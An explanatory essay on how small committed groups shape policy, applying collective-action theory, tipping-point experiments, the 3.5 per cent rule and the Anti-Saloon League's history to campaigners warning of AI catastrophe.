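# How small groups influence AI policy: committed minorities, AI-risk warnings and public opinion

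## Why a small group can outweigh a large public

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders and international agreements that govern how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Industry lobbyists, unions and child-safety groups try to shape it. So does a small group of people who believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, a danger they call existential risk. They are a committed minority, meaning a small part of a population that holds to a position whatever others do, and acts on it. Their warnings have had some effect on laws, summits and elections, though people disagree about how much and by what route.

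Most Americans tell pollsters they want the government to regulate AI, but their support has not settled the matter. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the same public ranks AI low among the problems it cares about, and that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome on low-ranking issues. Organised groups of a few hundred or a few thousand people have often had more influence over a law than the tens of millions who disagreed with them.

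### The collective action problem

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists before him had mostly assumed that they would. Clean air and lower taxes are collective goods, because nobody can keep them from the people who did nothing to win them. Each member of the group therefore does best by leaving the work to the others, and if everyone reasons that way, the work never gets done.

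Suppose a proposed rule would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people, or $1 billion in all, and would cost five firms in one industry $20 million each, or $100 million in all. If a $5 million lobbying campaign on either side would change the rule's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, each dollar of lobbying changes that chance by one in ten million. That change is worth $2 to a firm but only a ten-thousandth of a cent to a citizen. Only the firms would gain more than they spend, so only they lobby, and the rule probably fails even though its benefits are ten times its costs.

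In this example, each firm would profit even if it paid for the campaign alone, since its half of the $20 million is more than the $5 million cost. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He called large groups in which no single contribution makes a noticeable difference "latent", and thought they organise only under compulsion or when they can offer members a private benefit. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

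The lobbying figures available to Olson fitted the theory. Businesses accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, and 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Olson thought that a single industry has an outsized influence on questions that matter mainly to that industry, but that business as a whole is another large latent group, with no special advantage on broad national questions. AI may be turning from a narrow question into a broad one.

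### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many (Gustavsson 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). The usual names for the four combinations appear in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron.

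| Kind of politics | Who gains | Who pays | Usual course | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | The beneficiaries lobby quietly and meet little opposition | A subsidy for one product |
| Interest-group | A few | A few | Two organised sides bargain, then try to reopen the bargain | Unions and employers over unfair labour practices |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | The payers resist, and the measure needs someone to rouse the public | US car-safety laws of the 1960s |
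| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Organised sides rarely form, and ideology matters more | Social security |

AI-risk campaigners belong in the entrepreneurial row. The benefit they seek, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to everyone alive, while most of the direct cost would fall on the few firms that build the most capable systems. Olson expects the side with the widely shared benefit to lose. In one way, AI-risk campaigners are worse off than clean-air campaigners, who can find people with asthma. The future victims of an AI catastrophe do not yet know who they are, which is the reason Cameron gives for "future victims of gun violence" being a badly organised group.

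Cameron objects that Wilson's scheme cannot treat who bears the costs of a policy as a fixed starting point, because that is partly a result of politics. Cameron therefore sorts issues by which sides have organised. The objection seems right for AI. A company can describe a safety rule as hurting everybody, by slowing medical research or losing a lead to China, while campaigners can describe it as something a few billionaires would pay for. The description that prevails will help determine which row of the table the issue belongs in.

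### How widely shared causes sometimes win

Olson's theory does not easily explain the American environmental movement. Millions of people each benefit a little from clean air, while well-organised companies bear the costs, so national environmental groups should be weak or absent. Yet the Environmental Defense Fund grew from 45,000 members in 1980 to 125,000 about a decade later, and Congress passed strict laws over industry's objections. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Shep Melnick examined how the movement succeeded.

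A rich patron turns a latent group into something close to a privileged one. The Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller Brothers foundations, among others, paid for the advocacy groups' early work, so the groups did not have to collect small sums from people with little reason to give.

In the long run the groups depended on moral conviction, which Wilson called "purposive incentives". People gave money, and staff accepted poor pay, because they believed in the cause. A Sierra Club employee, comparing the group with industry's lobbyists, told a reporter that "they're mercenaries and we're true believers". Olson had thought economics a poor guide to such people, and expected groups devoted to lost causes to remain insignificant. But in a footnote on utopian movements he allowed that, if the prize is big enough, a tiny improvement in the odds of winning it can be worth more to one person than what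 that person gives up by helping.

Suppose that the invented rule from earlier, instead of being worth $10 a head, would remove a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that a campaigner values their own life at $10 million. A dollar of lobbying would then return 10 cents to the campaigner, which is a hundred thousand times the ordinary citizen's return but still a loss. If the campaigner cares about ten other lives as much as their own, the dollar returns $1.10 and is worth spending. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would have to care that much about roughly a thousand others to break even. A higher estimate of the risk can make up for less concern for strangers, and vice versa, and people with plenty of both have an unusually strong reason to act.

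Melnick thinks that groups that depend on their members' conviction are almost bound to spread an apocalyptic and moralistic message and to demonise their opponents, because this keeps members contributing.

The movement also had policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their time and reputation in getting a neglected proposal adopted. Melnick's model is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, journalists spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After this had happened a few times, the threat was often enough to sway legislators. Nader never organised consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Environmentalists copied his method with "The Dirty Dozen", a list of the twelve legislators they judged worst.

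According to Gustavsson, Wilson held that organised groups can rarely put a wholly new policy on the agenda without a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, a new political elite, or years of ideas building up through the mass media. This makes it hard to tell how much a small group contributed to a policy it wanted, because a dramatic event may have brought about the change without the group's help. Party competition raises the same problem. The Clean Air Act of 1970 became so demanding partly because President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, were trying to outdo each other.

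Companies sometimes want the same rule as moral campaigners. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists support Sunday closing laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Melnick accepts that this happens but thinks the bootleggers are usually junior partners, who don't start the policy and can't sustain it for long without the Baptists. The fact that a firm profited from a law is weak evidence that the firm caused it.

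The contest continues even after a law passes. In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that public attention soon fades and that regulators, without that scrutiny, come to serve the industries they regulate. Environmental reformers knew this argument and put strict deadlines in their statutes, along with a right for citizens to sue.

### Salience, intensity and issue publics

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A voter can want strict AI rules and still place AI twentieth on a list that starts with prices and health care. Intensity is how strongly a person holds a view, and so how much time, money or party loyalty they will give up for it. An issue public is the part of the public that cares enough about one issue to follow it and to act or vote on it.

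An issue can matter little to most of the country and intensely to a small "issue public". A legislator might have 500,000 constituents who favour an AI rule but never mention it, and 300 who oppose it, phone the office every week and vote on that issue alone. The legislator would hear only from the 300. AI-risk campaigners hope to be an equally committed group on the other side, and they have an advantage over many committed minorities because most people already say they favour AI regulation in general.

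The silent 500,000 still have some influence. Melnick uses the political scientist Douglas Arnold's term "inattentive publics" for voters who support a cause but pay no attention to what legislators do about it. Politicians know that these voters could start paying attention, and sometimes act early to prevent that. A small group that can attract publicity therefore has influence well beyond its numbers. A lawyer for one environmental group said that the group won when the media paid attention and lost when the issue was technical or settled in private.

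### Does policy follow the average citizen?

All of this assumes that public opinion has some influence once people become engaged. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page cast doubt on that in 2014. They took nearly 1,800 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US national policy, and estimated what share of middle-income and of affluent Americans favoured the change. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years. When they analysed all of these in one statistical model, they found that affluent Americans and organised interest groups, especially business groups, had a substantial influence on the result, while average citizens had almost none.

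Many journalists took this to mean that the government ignores ordinary people. Critics replied that ordinary and affluent people usually want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, notes that the correlation between middle-class and affluent preferences in the data was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical preferences and 0 no relation. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined how often each group gets its way in *When do the Rich Win?*. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), they found that the rich and the middle class agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, and that the rich won only a little more often when the two groups disagreed.

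The political scientist Peter Enns took the point further in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation* (2015). Enns found that even on issues where middle-income and affluent Americans diverge, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied, in a rejoinder quoted in Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle*, that there was too little of this coincidence to leave middle-income Americans satisfied with what their government does. If the middle class gets its way only when richer people happen to agree, it also has little power of its own.

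The newest criticism concerns the method of the 2005 article by Gilens that began this line of research. Gilens looked separately at the questions on which income groups differed. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox and gave a misleading picture of whose preferences policy reflects. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within the parts of a data set weakens, vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined.

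The strong claim that average opinion counts for nothing now looks doubtful. But critics mostly dispute the study's findings about income, and their objections leave its finding on organised interests largely intact. The study is also of limited use here because it averages over hundreds of issues, a few prominent and many obscure, and a small group's chances may depend a good deal on which kind it faces.

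### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on who may buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians defer to managers' expertise and settle the details with them in committees and private meetings. When voters are watching, or politicians think they are, those arrangements become a liability. Media coverage draws voters' attention to an issue, but the public can attend to only a few issues at a time, so most get little attention.

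The rule has exceptions. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviews Swiss referendums in which business lost noisy fights over immigration and executive pay but won one over inheritance tax, where companies stood together and persuaded the press that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Public attention removes the advantage of negotiating in private, but business keeps its money and its ability to frame a story. Powerful Danish unions have also used quiet politics.

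So a small group without an industry's money has two options. It can acquire expertise and access and compete while the public is paying little attention, which is when the companies are strongest, or it can draw public attention to the issue and accept that the public will raise its own worries too.

### The people who warn of AI catastrophe

For years, AI-risk campaigners kept their discussions mainly among researchers, company executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good and that supplied much of the field's early money and talent. Some have worked for the AI companies they worry about. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute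 in Berkeley, think nobody should build superintelligent AI under present conditions, and have recently turned to the general public. Protests still draw small crowds, and a march on the AI company Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Unlike other critics of AI, they worry most that people will lose control of systems more capable than any that now exist. Campaigners on present harms worry about lost jobs, surveillance, sexual deepfakes and children's safety. The two concerns overlap, and one person can hold both, but they differ in how the harm is distributed, which matters to Olson's argument. A woman humiliated by a deepfake, or a graduate who cannot find work, has a personal stake and can find others in the same position. An organiser told Transformer that the people most affected by a harm fight hardest. Extinction would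 affect everyone equally, so the people who fight it hardest tend to be those convinced by an argument.

That leaves two questions that people often conflate: whether a few people can change government policy, and whether warnings of extinction can recruit those few. The answer could be yes to one and no to the other. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 were passionate, but in Cameron's judgement they had no effect on American policy because they never agreed on a workable programme. A small AI group might equally win a law by talking about children or jobs, which would not show whether extinction warnings work. A message that has little effect on the average survey respondent may still persuade one listener in 10,000 to give up a career for the cause, which in a population of 300 million would be 30,000 people.

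## The 25 per cent experiment and the 3.5 per cent rule

Two well-known findings in social science, which activists and journalists sometimes quote as general laws of social change, seem to suggest that 30,000 committed people would be far too few. But the findings measure different things, and neither comes from a study of legislation. In the first, a committed minority had to make up about a quarter of a group before the rest changed its behaviour. A quarter of the United States would be some 85 million people. In the second, campaigns that brought out 3.5 per cent of a population at once almost always defeated the government they opposed. That share would be nearly 12 million Americans.

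### How the naming game worked

In this research, a tipping point is the share of committed people above which the rest of a group changes its behaviour. Sociologists had long guessed at its size from observation, but they could not repeat a historical event with a slightly larger group of activists. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) instead created small artificial communities and set the size of the committed minority in each.

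The experiment involved 194 people, recruited over the internet and divided into ten groups of between 20 and 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of the same person. Each typed a name for that person without seeing what the other was typing. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Each player then saw the partner's answer and went on to name the same picture with a new partner. Players were rewarded only for matching their current partner, not for agreeing as a group, but every group soon settled on a single name.

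Once no more than two ordinary players were still using a different name from the rest, the planted participants all began to enter the same new name, such as "Mary", and kept entering it until the game ended, whatever their partners did. They had been in the group from the start, in most cases entering nothing, and the ordinary players could not tell who they were.

The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one group whose minority was smaller than 25 per cent and one whose minority was 25 per cent or more. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21 per cent. In their groups, Centola and colleagues found on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players using the new name by the final round, and those who had tried it mostly went back to the old one. All five larger minorities succeeded. Those of 25 to 27 per cent converted 72 to 100 per cent of the ordinary players,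 and the one of 31 per cent converted all of them. In one pair, the successful minority had just one more member than the one that failed.

Ten groups is a small sample, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, so the experiment shows only that the threshold lay somewhere in that range. The more exact figures people quote come from a model.

### Why a few more people make such a difference

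In the model, each person remembers the names that their most recent partners used and picks the most common one. Centola and colleagues used earlier games on the same website to estimate that this memory lasts 12 meetings. The rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices in the new experiment.

Suppose that everyone except the committed minority uses the old name. An ordinary player will switch if at least 7 of their last 12 partners used the new one. At the start only committed members use it, so the player has to meet an unusual number of them in a short time. The chance of that rises steeply with the size of the minority:

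| Committed share of the group | Chance that 7 or more of the last 12 partners were committed | Ordinary members this would convert in a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 0.07 per cent | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 per cent | 0.39 per cent | About 3 |
| 25 per cent | 1.43 per cent | About 11 |

The minority in the last row is less than twice the size of the one in the first row, but people convert by chance about 21 times as often. These first converts then use the new name, so everyone else hears it slightly more than 25 per cent of the time and becomes more likely to convert. With a 15 per cent minority, the rare convert keeps meeting people who use the old name and soon switches back.

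The result also depends on how people choose when their memory is split six to six. If they choose at random, a 20 per cent minority gains about 1.6 per cent of the ordinary members and then stalls. A minority above 24.2 per cent does not stall, and the new name takes over. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold in their simulations.

The threshold rises when people remember more meetings, because a minority is then less likely to make up most of a person's remembered partners by chance. The minority needs only a little over 10 per cent of the group if people remember four meetings, but 40 per cent if they remember 100. Over 100 meetings, a 25 per cent minority has less than one chance in ten million of supplying most of a given person's partners. The threshold always stays below half, but it is about a quarter only if people remember about as much as these players did.

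The threshold also depends on whether people care which name wins. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent can succeed in the model. Centola and colleagues thought a bias toward the old name would require only marginally larger minorities, but that seems too optimistic for a strong bias. People who like the old name twice as much will switch only when more than 8 of their last 12 partners used the new one. By the same arithmetic, the threshold is then about 43 per cent.

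Sloane's press release for the University of Pennsylvania, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, left most of this out. Sloane wrote that the 25 per cent figure applies to "any kind of movement or initiative", but the paper describes 25 per cent as "not expected to be a universal value". Sloane also reported that minorities still won when the researchers doubled and tripled the payments for keeping the old name, but the paper's supplement describes that test only as a simulation.

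### Other estimates of the threshold

Seven years earlier, *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) had reported a much lower threshold from a simulation, with committed members making up about 10 per cent of the population. Each simulated person holds one opinion, the other, or both, and a speaker voices one of their opinions at random. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the alternative. Otherwise, the listener adds it to their own. Above the 10 per cent threshold, everyone else quickly adopts the committed members' opinion. Below it, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. In *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release from the researchers' university, RPI, one of them compared that wait to the age of the universe, and likened the spread of opinion above 10 per cent to the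 uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt.

The two models differ only in the rule for how people change their minds, so that rule accounts for the whole gap between 10 and 25 per cent. In the earlier model, a person who hears the new opinion once adopts it alongside the old one. In the later model, people wait until the new name is more likely than the old one to match what others say. Xie and colleagues recommend their model for situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion, a condition that does not fit senators or technology companies well.

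Smaller changes to the rules also change the threshold. If only the listener updates, it falls to about 7 per cent, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). If people differ in how committed they are, it can be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this work.

Real examples are harder to find. Xie and colleagues mention that the American civil-rights movement arose shortly after Black Americans passed 10 per cent of the population. But Black Americans had been above 10 per cent throughout the nineteenth century, so the timing is weak evidence for the model.

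Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody stood to lose from a completed change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes an experiment in which players did have something to lose. The researchers put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members, and had them choose repeatedly between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue. As the rounds passed, one player after another began to earn more from green, until nearly all of them would have gained if the whole group had switched. But players whose colour differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most. The researchers planted no activists, so the players had to start any change themselves.

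Andreoni and colleagues could calculate each group's tipping threshold in advance. The threshold is the share of people who must already have switched before someone who doesn't expect to influence anyone else would gain by switching. It equals one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of the new colour to the maximum penalty. A benefit worth 14 per cent of the penalty gives a threshold of 43 per cent, and a benefit worth 40 per cent of it gives a threshold of 30 per cent.

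All six groups with a 30 per cent threshold changed colour, as did five of the six with a 23 per cent threshold, but none of the six with a 43 per cent threshold did. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that in the 43 per cent groups no more than a fifth of the players ever chose green, even after almost everyone had come to prefer it. Another six groups could set the penalties themselves, but they set them too high and only one changed colour.

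A simple poll worked much better. With the threshold still at 43 per cent, Andreoni and colleagues let players state their preferred colour, and five of six groups then switched. The payoffs stayed the same, but players learned that others wanted the same thing they did. Across all the conditions, most of the pioneers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even when their group eventually changed. Pioneers also tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

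Researchers have recently repeated the naming game with groups of language models. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures the critical share separately for different models, word pairs and population sizes of up to 10,000 agents, and finds that the outcome becomes more predictable as the population grows. Language models tend to favour one word over another from the start, so *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tests each pair in both directions. It defines the threshold as the smallest minority that succeeds in half of the runs, whereas Centola and colleagues required success in 99 per cent of their simulations when they compared memory lengths, so thresholds from different papers are not strictly comparable. These experiments are mainly relevant to how groups of AI agents might go wrong, and are weak evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network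 Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language models are inconsistent and biased in social simulations.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) lists estimates of the critical share ranging from 3.5 to 40 per cent. The 3.5 per cent figure comes from a different kind of research, on uprisings.

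The 3.5 per cent rule comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth believed in 2006 that only violence brought about major political change, and was challenged at a workshop to prove it. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent the next two years collecting cases. An overview by the Commons Library, an archive for activists, describes the original dataset as 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with "maximalist" goals such as overthrowing a government or winning territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones.

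Chenoweth later compared the campaigns by size and presented the 3.5 per cent rule in a TEDx talk in 2013. Size meant the number of people seen at a campaign's largest single event, as a share of the national population. This measure left out sympathisers who stayed at home and did not add up attendance over time. The animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere illustrates this with the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Somewhere between 15 and 26 million Americans took part over that summer, well above 3.5 per cent of the country, but the rule would have required more than 11 million to turn out at once.

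No campaign in the original data had failed after passing 3.5 per cent. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) has since reported an exception, the uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014, which failed decisively although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent, so the threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. A Harvard Kennedy School web page wrongly describes the rule as an observation that most successful movements mobilised at least that share.

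It is also unclear how much the crowds themselves accomplished. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter as much as numbers, and often come first. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks when so many people could protest peacefully in the first place. A regime that cannot or will not stop millions from marching may already be losing control, in which case the march is partly a symptom of the coming collapse.

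Nobody had heard of the 3.5 per cent rule when the campaigns in the dataset took place, so they were not aiming for that number. Chenoweth warns that the rule may fail once organisers pursue it, particularly if they skip the years of preparation that earlier movements put in. It may also not apply to reform movements, Chenoweth warns, because their goals differ from those of the campaigns in the data. Chenoweth has also found that mass movements of both kinds have succeeded less often in recent years.

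### AI campaigners and the two numbers

At least one AI group, Stop AI, has planned around the 3.5 per cent rule. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of AI that is smarter than people, and wrote in an undated proposal, "We plan to hit that 3.5% population threshold". It planned to do this through protest and peaceful civil disobedience, first in the United States and then in China and Russia. Stop AI acknowledges that the research concerns the overthrow of tyrannical governments, but argues that the US government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. That is a very broad use of "tyrannical", and Chenoweth's measure of success, a change of regime or of borders, still doesn't cover a ban on a technology.

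In the proposal, Stop AI also cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, and takes this as a sign that the target is within reach. But answering a poll takes much less commitment than civil disobedience, which can end in arrest. Stop AI also credits the British climate group Just Stop Oil with winning its first demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with far less than 1 per cent of the population. If that is right, campaigners don't need 3.5 per cent. The plan may no longer be current, since Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI has said it removed two of its founders in 2025.

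Climate campaigners had already used the 3.5 per cent rule. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* is a sympathetic critique of Extinction Rebellion's use of it. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* blames the rule's over-extension more than the original research, and points out that removing an autocrat is a much simpler aim than securing a complex set of climate policies.

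PauseAI, a separate group that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, also hopes for large crowds. In a scenario quoted in a discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people, about 1.5 per cent of the British population, march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026). Growing from that number to a million at the scenario's rate would take nearly seven years.

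An AI campaign built on the 25 per cent figure is harder to find. PauseAI's leaders want a "critical mass" within two or three years, but they draw on a different idea of Centola's. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, uses his work on "complex contagion", which found that people take up costly or controversial behaviour only after repeated contact with several others they trust. That is a reason to recruit through friends and colleagues, and it doesn't depend on any particular percentage. Da Rui and Fournes also expect that many people worry about AI in private but say nothing because they assume their view is unpopular, and that each person who speaks up will make it easier for the next. The poll in the blue and green experiment is reasonable evidence that this can happen, at least in groups of 20.

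### From conventions and revolutions to laws

No one in the naming game made money from the old name. AI companies expect to make a great deal of money from building more capable systems, and they can spend some of it on resisting change. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the students who raised the penalties on each other. They blocked a change that nearly all of them wanted, even though no company was paying them to. More pressure from activists doesn't always help. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models the spread of green habits and concludes that the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the new behaviour is for them.

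Players in the naming game also met committed members in proportion to their share of the group, and those members never tired or compromised. People who worry about AI catastrophe are concentrated in a few cities and professions and spend a lot of time with each other. Most Americans could go years without meeting one, so even a large national minority might never produce the run of encounters that converts people in the model.

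The experiment's findings probably transfer best to small, closed groups. Centola and colleagues say their results may describe organisations, which have clear boundaries and reward people for fitting in with their peers. In an AI company with 2,000 researchers, 500 who always insisted on delaying a release until certain safety tests were complete might make that the norm. Such a convention could matter a good deal for safety without any change in the law.

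A US federal statute can pass without most Americans changing a habit. It usually needs 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Habits and laws do influence each other, and *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that legislation which triggers a change in norms often results from earlier changes in attitudes and growing social pressure. Smoking in public places is the usual example. But changing laws by first changing attitudes is slow, and many AI-risk campaigners think they have only a few years.

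Chenoweth's reasons why large crowds succeed partly apply in a democracy. Such crowds impose economic and political costs on a government, show that many more people sympathise, and persuade some of the government's supporters to defect. But a legislator can learn about public sympathy from a poll, and can lose an election without any street protests. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels in February 2026 at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Whether a politician in that position has enough support depends on how many of their own voters would remember the issue on polling day, and in a close race far fewer than 3.5 per cent could be enough.

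## The Anti-Saloon League and the gun lobby

Single-issue voters choose between candidates on one issue alone, and in a close race they can decide who wins even if they make up only one or two per cent of the electorate. The Anti-Saloon League relied on such voters to help put a national ban on alcohol into the US Constitution in 1919. The American gun lobby has relied on them for decades to stop most new gun laws in Congress, including one that nine in ten Americans said they wanted.

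### Wayne Wheeler's method

By 1893 the American temperance movement had hundreds of thousands of supporters but had achieved little. Its best-known organisation, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, also campaigned for vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had a policy on post offices. The Anti-Saloon League, which the minister Howard Hyde Russell had just founded in Ohio, worked only on alcohol. One of its first full-time employees was Wayne Wheeler. Daniel Okrent describes Wheeler's career in *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an article in Smithsonian magazine.

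Wheeler asked candidates whether they would vote for the League's bills, and told League supporters to back those who said yes, whatever their party and however much they drank in private. If candidates said no, or broke their promise once in office, the League campaigned for their opponents.

"I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities," Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens. If the League controlled 6 per cent of the vote, it would lose a referendum on alcohol in which everybody else disagreed with it. But it would decide an election in which the other 94 per cent split evenly between two candidates over other issues.

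In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting state legislators, nearly half the total, and all 70 lost. It then campaigned against the governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to a bill that would let each town vote on whether to allow saloons. The League failed to find another Republican to run against Herrick in 1905, so it backed the Democrat, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*. It held more than 300 rallies. Wheeler got hold of a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick, and sent thousands of photographed copies to churches on the Sunday before the vote.

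Herrick had won his first term by the largest margin in Ohio's history. He lost his second race, while every other Republican running statewide won. A general swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, although he may have had other weaknesses.

### From Ohio to the Constitution

In 1913 the League announced that it would seek a constitutional amendment. The main argument against a national ban had been that liquor taxes supplied as much as 40 per cent of federal revenue. The new income tax, which the League had helped Western populists to get ratified, removed that argument.

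A constitutional amendment needed the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and ratification by 36 of the 48 states. In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, well short of two-thirds. Three years later both houses passed what became the Eighteenth Amendment with more than the required votes, and the 36th state ratified it in January 1919.

Between the two House votes, the League campaigned in the 1916 elections and the United States entered the First World War. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), a historical essay, says Prohibition would have been unlikely without the war. The League asked Americans to choose between "Booze or Coal" and reminded them that the big brewers had German names, so anyone who defended beer risked looking disloyal. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* puts more weight on events before the war, describing prohibition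 as already widely popular and crediting the League and its allies with electing the necessary two-thirds of Congress in November 1916, five months before the country went to war. Wheeler made much the same claim, but he was writing a decade later and had a reputation to protect.

There is good evidence of broad support before the war. By 1913, nearly half the area of the United States was dry, largely because majorities in towns and counties had voted to ban saloons. Measuring by area overstates the League's support, because it did badly in big cities. The same year, the House voted 246 to 95 to override a presidential veto of a bill to stop people shipping alcohol into dry states. Many Americans who did not object to drinking disliked saloons, whose keepers often ran gambling and prostitution on the side, according to Ohio State University's history of the brewing industry. Progressive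 reformers wanted to rein in the brewers as they did the oil and meat companies.

In *Constitutional Choices*, the political scientists Ley and Clayton point out that popularity does not explain why neither major party ever endorsed the Prohibition amendment in its platform. One or both had repeatedly endorsed the period's other amendments, on the income tax, the direct election of senators and votes for women. Alcohol split both parties' supporters, and in 1917 the House had 216 Republicans, 210 Democrats and nine members of smaller parties, so neither major party could risk losing a bloc of voters. Ley and Clayton argue that party leaders used the amendment process to take the pressure off themselves. In the House, 69 per cent of each major party's members voted for the amendment.

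The League also benefited from divided opponents. Alcohol was the country's fifth-largest industry, but the brewers expected any law to exempt beer and left much of the fighting to the distillers.

The League probably deserves most of the credit for making Congress vote on a measure that neither party wanted to take responsibility for, and the war probably explains much of why the states ratified it so quickly. Okrent's claim in Smithsonian magazine that what carried ratification through the states "had nothing to do with political organizing" seems too strong. The League had spent years electing dry state legislators, and Okrent also reports that Wheeler secretly started the Senate investigation that exposed the brewers' funding of a German-American group and turned opinion further against the brewers.

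### Why the victory did not last

National Prohibition lasted just under 14 years. Drinking fell at first, but by the mid-1920s New York's police commissioner estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal bars. Wheeler's method could sway a few hundred legislators who feared losing their seats, but it gave him no similar leverage over the millions of drinkers whose cooperation enforcement required. The federal bureau in charge of enforcement was also corrupt and short of money.

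The League had also made enemies of people it later needed. According to Humanities, its leaders had attacked Germans and disparaged Catholics, and immigrants in the cities felt the law was aimed at them. At the time, cities were becoming home to most Americans. The Volstead Act, which set out how the government would enforce the amendment, surprised many supporters of a ban with its severity.

By 1926 members of Congress were questioning the League's election spending, according to Westerville Public Library's *Wayne Wheeler*. Wheeler died the next year, and Time's *To Make a Better Country* soon reported that the League "has not been the same since". Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League* suggests that the League had less effect in the 1928 presidential election because its audience was already Republican. A group whose members always vote for one party cannot credibly threaten to support the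 other.

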